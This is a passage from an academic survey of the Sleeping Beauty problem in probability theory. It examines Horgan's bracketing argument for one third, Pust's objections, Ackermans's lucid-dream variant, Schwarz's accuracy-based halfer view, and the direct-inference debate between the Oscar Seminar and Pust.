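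This account suits Horgan best. Beauty has the property of being located on a Monday on one day and lacks it on the next, so its probability need not be 1 or 0. She has properties even while asleep, and if the coin lands heads, she occupies the position that H-Tue describes. If we give weights to positions within worlds as well as to whole worlds, each of the four possibilities can have a probability of 1/4. Horgan later described his possibilities as "essentially temporal", which fits this account well.

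On Lewis's account, Horgan would have to qualify his remark that H-Tue is consistent with the information Beauty had on Sunday, though his calculation does not depend on it. Only the non-indexical part of that information is consistent with H-Tue, because on Sunday she also ascribed to herself the property of being located on a Sunday.

The dispute then depends on whether sleeping positions count. If they do, Horgan's update works. If only positions in which Beauty can ascribe properties to herself count, H-Tue is excluded, and conditionalizing on being awake changes nothing, as in Pust's original objection. Lewis was himself a halfer, so his account of belief evidently doesn't require accepting 1/3.

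Pust's later work suggests a reason for leaving out the sleeping positions. Some philosophers assess credences partly by how accurate they would be in worlds that contain no agents. Pust doubts that this is coherent, since such a world contains no credences to assess. The parallel with Beauty is loose, because on the Tuesday after heads she still exists and has beliefs about the experiment, even though she cannot consider them.

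Another person could also have the credences Horgan wants, without any change to the rules for Beauty. Suppose a nurse sits beside Beauty's curtained bed on both days, and the researchers erase the nurse's memory of Monday however the coin lands. Before opening the curtain, the nurse should give each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4. If she then finds Beauty awake, her credence in heads should fall to 1/3. A Lewisian halfer can agree, because the nurse is conscious on both days after either result. On Lewis's account of belief, the nurse learns that she has the property of being located on a day when the researchers wake Beauty, and Beauty can ascribe the same property to herself.

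Unlike the nurse, Beauty knows that she is Beauty. She could set this knowledge aside too, but she would then have to restore it, and the result would depend on her starting credences. If she starts with 1/4 for each combination of coin result and day, and divides it equally among the people conscious then, her credence in heads after learning that she is Beauty is 1/3. If she instead starts with 1/2 for being Beauty and 1/2 for being the nurse, and splits each half equally between heads and tails, her credence in heads after learning that she is Beauty is 1/2. The nurse's case therefore shows that someone could rationally give H-Tue a credence of 1/4, but not that Beauty should start from the nurse's credences.

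### How much the requirement excludes

On each account, Pust can apply his earlier requirement that a body of information should be one that a rational person could have as her total evidence. His 2021 paper shows how far such a requirement extends if ideally rational people are always certain of their present credences. A detective whose credence is 0.6 that the fingerprints on the safe are Ted's would then be certain that her credence is now 0.6. Once she became certain that they were Ted's, she would be certain that her credence was now 1. Her new certainty about her credence would replace the earlier one, so she would not simply be adding the fact about the fingerprints to what she was already certain of.

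She also cannot set aside the fingerprints alone, because she would still be certain that she was certain of them, and no ideally rational person could be in that state. The fingerprints therefore present the same kind of difficulty as "I am conscious now". Pust had treated the two cases differently in 2007, and by 2021 he was inclined to reject the standard Bayesian definition of evidence altogether.

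The obvious repair is to exclude facts about the detective's own credences from the calculation. Pust objects that we would then have to ask how confident she would be if she were ideally rational and certain of the fingerprints, but not certain that she was certain. Her being in that state is impossible, so any answer is trivially true on the standard semantics for counterfactuals. He could make the same objection to asking how confident Beauty would be of heads if she were considering the coin without being sure that she was conscious.

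Horgan can reply that a requirement with this result must be too strong, because fingerprints are plainly evidence. This is a serious objection to applying the requirement to every case. Pust can avoid it by relying only on the certainty of "I am awake now", without also assuming that rational people know all their own credences. But he would then need to explain why the impossibility of having a body of information matters in Beauty's case and not in the detective's.

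Pust accepts comparisons between two complete bodies of evidence, and thinks people mistake these for cases where one piece of evidence raises a probability. Horgan could say that Beauty's total evidence on Sunday supports heads to degree 1/2 and her total evidence on waking supports it to degree 1/3. But that assumes the 1/3 answer that his calculation was supposed to establish.

Another of Pust's examples is more useful to Horgan. Given that the National Security Agency has surveilled someone, the probability that she is certain of this is quite low. Yet if she were certain of it, she should also be certain that she is certain. Information can therefore give a claim weak support even though anyone certain of the information should be certain of the claim. Horgan says much the same about the retained information and "I am awake now". The cases differ because someone who doesn't know whether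 the agency has surveilled her can have the low conditional credence, whereas nobody in Beauty's position can have a credence of 3/4 in "I am awake now".

### Other arguments for one third

Even if the rejoinder succeeds, it defeats only one argument for 1/3 and does not establish 1/2. It does not affect Elga's argument or Dorr and Arntzenius's, since neither requires "I am conscious now" to have a probability below 1.

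In *Direct Inference, Reichenbach's Principle, and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Horgan also defends an argument for 1/3 from a group led by John Pollock. The argument uses direct inference, which infers a probability for a single case from what holds in general for cases of that kind. Pust criticised the use of direct inference in a separate 2011 paper. His separate objection to updating over time on indexical beliefs is that a person could not have had any earlier credence in what she now expresses with "today".

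## Later attempts to rescue the updating argument

In Horgan's original argument, Beauty brackets "I am awake now", which Pust says nobody can rationally doubt while considering it. Defenders of 1/3 have tried two ways to avoid this objection. One is to have Beauty bracket something else she knows. The other is to drop bracketing and suppose that, earlier the same day, she was conscious but did not yet know whether the experimenters would wake her.

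### Conditionalizing on old information

Horgan and Mahtani (2013), in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, derive 1/3 from a principle they call generalized conditionalization. According to Horgan (2015), in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*, the principle extends the usual rule in two ways. A person may assign probabilities to possibilities about the present, such as H-Mon and T-Tue, that were not among her possibilities beforehand. She may also apply Horgan's bracketing method to something she has known for a while. Horgan and Mahtani's argument for 1/3 uses a form of the principle they call "synchronic conditionalization on old information".

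The following reconstruction shows how this could work for Beauty. On Sunday she learned the rule that the researchers will not wake her on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. When she wakes, she brackets this rule and keeps "I am awake now". She still knows that it is Monday or Tuesday and that the coin is fair, but nothing she has kept connects the coin with the day, so each of the four combinations of coin result and day gets 1/4. She then restores the rule. Because she is awake, the rule excludes H-Tue, and the probability of heads becomes (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3.

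These are the same numbers as in Horgan's earlier argument, but someone could now hold them as credences. A woman who woke in the laboratory without having heard the rule could reasonably give H-Tue a credence of 1/4. Pust's first five steps hold for her, since "I am awakened today" has probability 1 throughout. The sixth step, that H-Tue has probability 0 given a waking today, fails because it depends on the bracketed rule. This fits Horgan and Mahtani's claim that their argument is immune to the two attacks Pust made in 2008 on other arguments for 1/3.

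A halfer can still object to the way Beauty restores the rule, which tells her more than that today is not H-Tue. Suppose that without it she is evenly divided between the actual rule and a rival, on which the researchers wake her on both days whatever the coin does. The four combinations of coin and rule contain seven possible wakings:

| Coin and rule | Possible wakings | Halfer's credence in each waking | Thirder's credence in each waking |
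|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, actual rule | 1 | 1/4 | 1/7 |
| Heads, rival rule | 2 | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| Tails, actual rule | 2 | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| Tails, rival rule | 2 | 1/8 | 1/7 |

Conditionalizing on the actual rule leaves the first and third rows. The halfer's credence in heads is then (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8), or 1/2, and the thirder's is 1/3. A person could have either set of starting credences. Bracketing old information can therefore meet Pust's requirement without settling the answer, which still depends on how Beauty divides her credence among possible wakings.

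Pust raised several objections in his reply, *Beauty and Generalized Conditionalization* (2014). Horgan denies that they undermine the argument but grants that they show it needs further elaboration, and he offers elaborations he considers independently plausible. Ackermans treats Pust's 2008, 2013 and 2014 papers as objections to updating at a single time, and tries to avoid them by having Beauty update over time.

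### Pust's argument against updating over time

Pust raises a different objection, about updating over time, in *Conditionalization and Essentially Indexical Credence* (2012). To conditionalize on new evidence, a person needs to have had an earlier credence in it. Pust argues that she cannot have had one if the evidence is essentially indexical. Ackermans reports that Pust argues this separately for three accounts of indexical belief, and that the arguments have much the same structure.

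In his reply, Ackermans adopts an account on which indexical sentences express propositions. Pust holds that a person can entertain such a proposition only at a single time. Beauty's difficulty would then be that on Sunday she had no credence at all in what she now believes, rather than a credence of 0 in "today is Monday".

The objection extends beyond Horgan's argument. Thirders and Lewisian halfers both have Beauty conditionalize on an indexical belief when the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. If nobody can conditionalize on such a belief, this step is a problem for everyone except double halfers.

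### Beauty's lucid dreams

In Ackermans's story, Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows that she is dreaming, on both Monday and Tuesday mornings. While dreaming, she reasons perfectly and remembers what the researchers told her on Sunday. However the coin lands, they wake her on Monday afternoon and erase her memories of the day that evening. They wake her on Tuesday afternoon only if the coin landed tails. If it landed heads, she still dreams on Tuesday morning but then stays asleep. She cannot tell a Monday dream from a Tuesday dream.

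During a dream, all four possibilities about today are open to Beauty, and Ackermans argues that she should give each a credence of 1/4. Her credence in heads should still be 1/2, because she has this dream whichever way the coin lands. Her credence in Monday should also be 1/2, because nothing she knows favours one day over the other.

Ackermans also argues that the coin and the day are independent for Beauty, even though together they determine whether the researchers will wake her. He compares her to someone who does not know whether it is Monday. A friend tosses a coin, hides the result, and promises to raise his hand in a minute if and only if the coin landed tails or it is Monday. Until the minute is up, the person learns nothing about the coin or the day from the promise.

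When the researchers wake Beauty, she conditionalizes on "the researchers awaken me today":

P(awakened today) = P(Monday) × 1 + P(Tuesday) × P(tails | Tuesday) = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2) = 3/4

P(heads | awakened today) = (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3

Horgan's 1/4 and 3/4 are now credences that Beauty actually has in the morning, and she moves to 1/3 in the afternoon by ordinary conditionalization.

In the 2026 paper, Ackermans shows that a Lewisian halfer has a problem even if Beauty does not divide her credence equally between the days. Let x be Beauty's dreaming credence in H-Mon. If her dreaming credence in heads is 1/2, her credence in heads on waking is x/(x + 1/2). This is below 1/2 whenever she gives any credence to H-Tue. If x is 0.45, the result is about 0.47. A halfer could avoid this by holding that Beauty is certain in her dream that it is Monday. But then she would learn nothing when the experimenters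 told her so later, and her credence in heads could not rise to 2/3.

Dorr and Arntzenius had also given Beauty an experience on the Tuesday after heads, but in their stories she can later discover that it is H-Tue. Darren Bradley objected to Dorr that in the original experiment she can never learn this, so she should not conditionalize on its being false. In Ackermans's story she cannot learn it either, because she stays asleep.

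Ackermans answers Bradley's objection with another example. A woman knows only that it is June and gives each of the 30 days equal credence. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands heads and it is not June 1, she will die in five seconds. She survives. By conditionalization, her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to (1/60)/(31/60), or 1/31. She could never have learned that she had died, but it would be absurd to keep heads at 1/2 by moving all her credence in "heads and not June 1" to "heads and June 1".

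### Why the 2008 objection fails here

Pust's seven-step argument requires Beauty to be certain that she is conscious, which she can be in her dream. It also requires probabilities to be credences that somebody could have, and Beauty's dreaming credences clearly are. The argument fails at the fourth step, which gives probability 1 to "I am conscious now only if I am awakened today by the experimenters". Beauty is conscious in her dream without knowing whether the experimenters will wake her that day. In a footnote to *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) makes a similar point, siding with Horgan against Pust on whether H-Tue can have a positive probability.

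Ackermans says that Beauty's dreaming credence in the fourth statement is 0, but this conflicts with his own calculation. He reads "the researchers awaken me today" as tenseless, so it includes an awakening later in the day. Since Beauty is certain that she is conscious, the fourth statement is then as probable as "the researchers awaken me today", which has probability 3/4. Her credence would be 0 if "awakened" meant "already awakened", but then she could not conditionalize on the same claim in the afternoon. The error does not affect his case against Pust, because both values are below 1.

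Ackermans's argument also requires that Beauty be unable to rule out H-Tue while she dreams. If the researchers erase her memories only after tails, she will remember Monday when she dreams on the Tuesday after heads. If she dreams without such memories, she can rule out H-Tue. She is then already certain that the researchers will wake her that day, so she learns nothing new by waking. Ackermans accepts that his argument does not apply to this version. Horgan specified in 2007 that Beauty's sleep is dreamless, but Elga and Lewis do not say whether she dreams. In both of their versions, the researchers erase Monday's memories however the coin lands.

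### Keeping track of "today"

The dream also helps with Pust's 2012 objection, because it gives Beauty an earlier credence from the same day. At 11:00, she wonders whether the researchers will awaken her today. If "today" refers to the whole day, as Ackermans proposes, the proposition she considers then is the same one she learns to be true at 13:00. She must also know that the day has not changed in between, and she does, because she dreams every morning and the researchers wake her only in the afternoon.

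Ackermans has a second answer to the claim that indexical propositions last only an instant. A person who knows at 13:00 that it is Monday should still know it at 13:01, even if she must now entertain a new proposition to do so. So there must be some rule for carrying credences from an indexical proposition to its successor when too little time has passed to affect its truth or relevance. Ackermans proposes that she imagine having received the new information earlier, conditionalize on it at that point, and carry the result forward.

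Suppose that at 12:00 a woman has no idea what day it is, and that the local shop closes only on Mondays. Her credence that the shop is open today is 6/7. At 12:05 she learns that it is Monday or Tuesday. If she conditionalizes her 12:00 credences on its being Monday or Tuesday at 12:00, her credence that the shop is open today becomes 1/2, which is plainly what it should be at 12:05. By the same method, Beauty's 13:00 credence in heads equals her 11:00 credence in heads given that the researchers awaken her today, which is 1/3.

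On this second answer, Pust is right that Beauty is not strictly conditionalizing on what she has just learned, but it would be hard to reject the method for Beauty and keep it for the shop. Neither answer would help her update directly from Sunday in the original story, because on Sunday "today" refers to a different day.

### Does dreaming change the case?

So far, 1/3 is the answer only for a Beauty who dreams. Ackermans extends it to a Beauty who does not dream by relying on the principle that people with the same relevant evidence should have the same credences. Once both women are awake, the only extra thing the dreamer knows is that she dreams every morning. Since she does so whether the coin lands heads or tails, this is not evidence about the coin.

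A halfer can reply that rational credences depend on more than present evidence, and Schwarz argues for this in detail. Schwarz agrees that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3, but thinks she should update her Sunday beliefs in whichever way she can expect to bring her closest to the truth. If the coin lands tails, she will wake with the same beliefs on Monday and Tuesday, and Schwarz averages their accuracy over the two days. H-Mon therefore has a weight of 1/2, and T-Mon and T-Tue have 1/4 each. On any standard measure of accuracy, the best credences equal these weights, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. If Beauty is conscious on both days after heads too, each of the four possibilities has a weight of 1/4, and ruling out H-Tue brings her credence in heads to 1/3. Her evidence about the coin is the same in both cases, but the best credence is different.

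Ackermans replies that Schwarz's result depends on a detail that should not matter. Schwarz has the researchers erase Beauty's memories of Monday only after tails. In Lewis's version they also erase them after heads, so when she wakes on Wednesday after heads, her beliefs also come directly from her Sunday ones. H-Mon must then share its weight with Wednesday, which cuts it to 1/4, and the rule gives 1/3. In Elga's version it gives 3/7. It is strange for Beauty's credence on Monday to depend on what she will remember on Wednesday, when she knows it is not Wednesday.

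Ackermans repairs the rule for the halfer by averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all three versions if she does not dream. If she dreams in Lewis's version, it gives 1/4 for each possibility during the dream and 1/3 on waking. (Ackermans's text has 1/2 for the waking credence, but conditionalizing on the dreaming credences gives 1/3, and his next point depends on dreaming making a difference.) So a halfer can consistently hold that dreaming changes the answer.

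Against this position, Ackermans argues that a Beauty who has not dreamed can still work out what she would have believed if she had. If those credences would have been rational, and the dreamer forgets nothing between dreaming and waking, he sees no reason why the other Beauty should not adopt the result. He adds that if accuracy is what matters, Beauty should also care about her accuracy after the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. If that stage is given equal weight, her best credence in heads on waking becomes about 0.42 under the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy.

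The first reply is good against anyone who thinks credence should follow evidence. It has less force against Schwarz, who already accepts that the evidence supports 1/3 but denies that this settles what Beauty should believe. Ackermans claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to Lewisian halfers, and says his 2026 argument does not refute double halfers. Pust therefore still has a position to defend, but he would have to deny that the dreaming Beauty can conditionalize when the researchers wake her.

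### Direct inference in place of updating

Another argument for 1/3 starts from general probabilities and does not require Beauty to doubt that she is awake. The Oscar Seminar, a University of Arizona group that included Pollock and Horgan, gave this argument in *An Objectivist Argument for Thirdism* (2008). They consider all the times in a 72-hour run of the experiment. Suppose Beauty judges that she woke between 10 and 11 minutes ago, and she remembers no earlier waking. This description fits one of the run's 4,320 minutes after heads and two after tails. With a fair coin, the general probability of heads at such times is therefore 1/3. By direct inference, Beauty should adopt the general probability for the most specific kind of case she knows herself to be in, which is 1/3. Pust (2011) objected that she can equally well reason that this is the toss in a run of the experiment, for which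 the general probability of heads is 1/2. That inference concerns a toss and a run, while the Seminar's also concerns a time. Pust thinks the preference for more specific information applies only between descriptions of the same number of things, so neither inference defeats the other and Beauty can conclude nothing.

Thorn (2011), in *Undercutting defeat via reference properties of differing arity*, replies with the example of a cinema that showed a comedy to ninety people and a documentary to ten others. If we know only that Pat saw one of the films, the probability that it was the documentary is clearly 1/10. Yet on Pust's restriction, the fact that one of the two films was a documentary would support a rival answer of 1/2, which would cancel the answer of 1/10. Horgan later defended the Seminar by defining when one description is logically stronger than another even if they concern different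 numbers of things. The cinema case is strong evidence that Pust's restriction is too narrow, but the Seminar also depends on the assumption that Beauty may treat the present as a random moment in the run. A halfer who refuses to treat today as a random draw from the days of the experiment can reject this assumption for the same reason.
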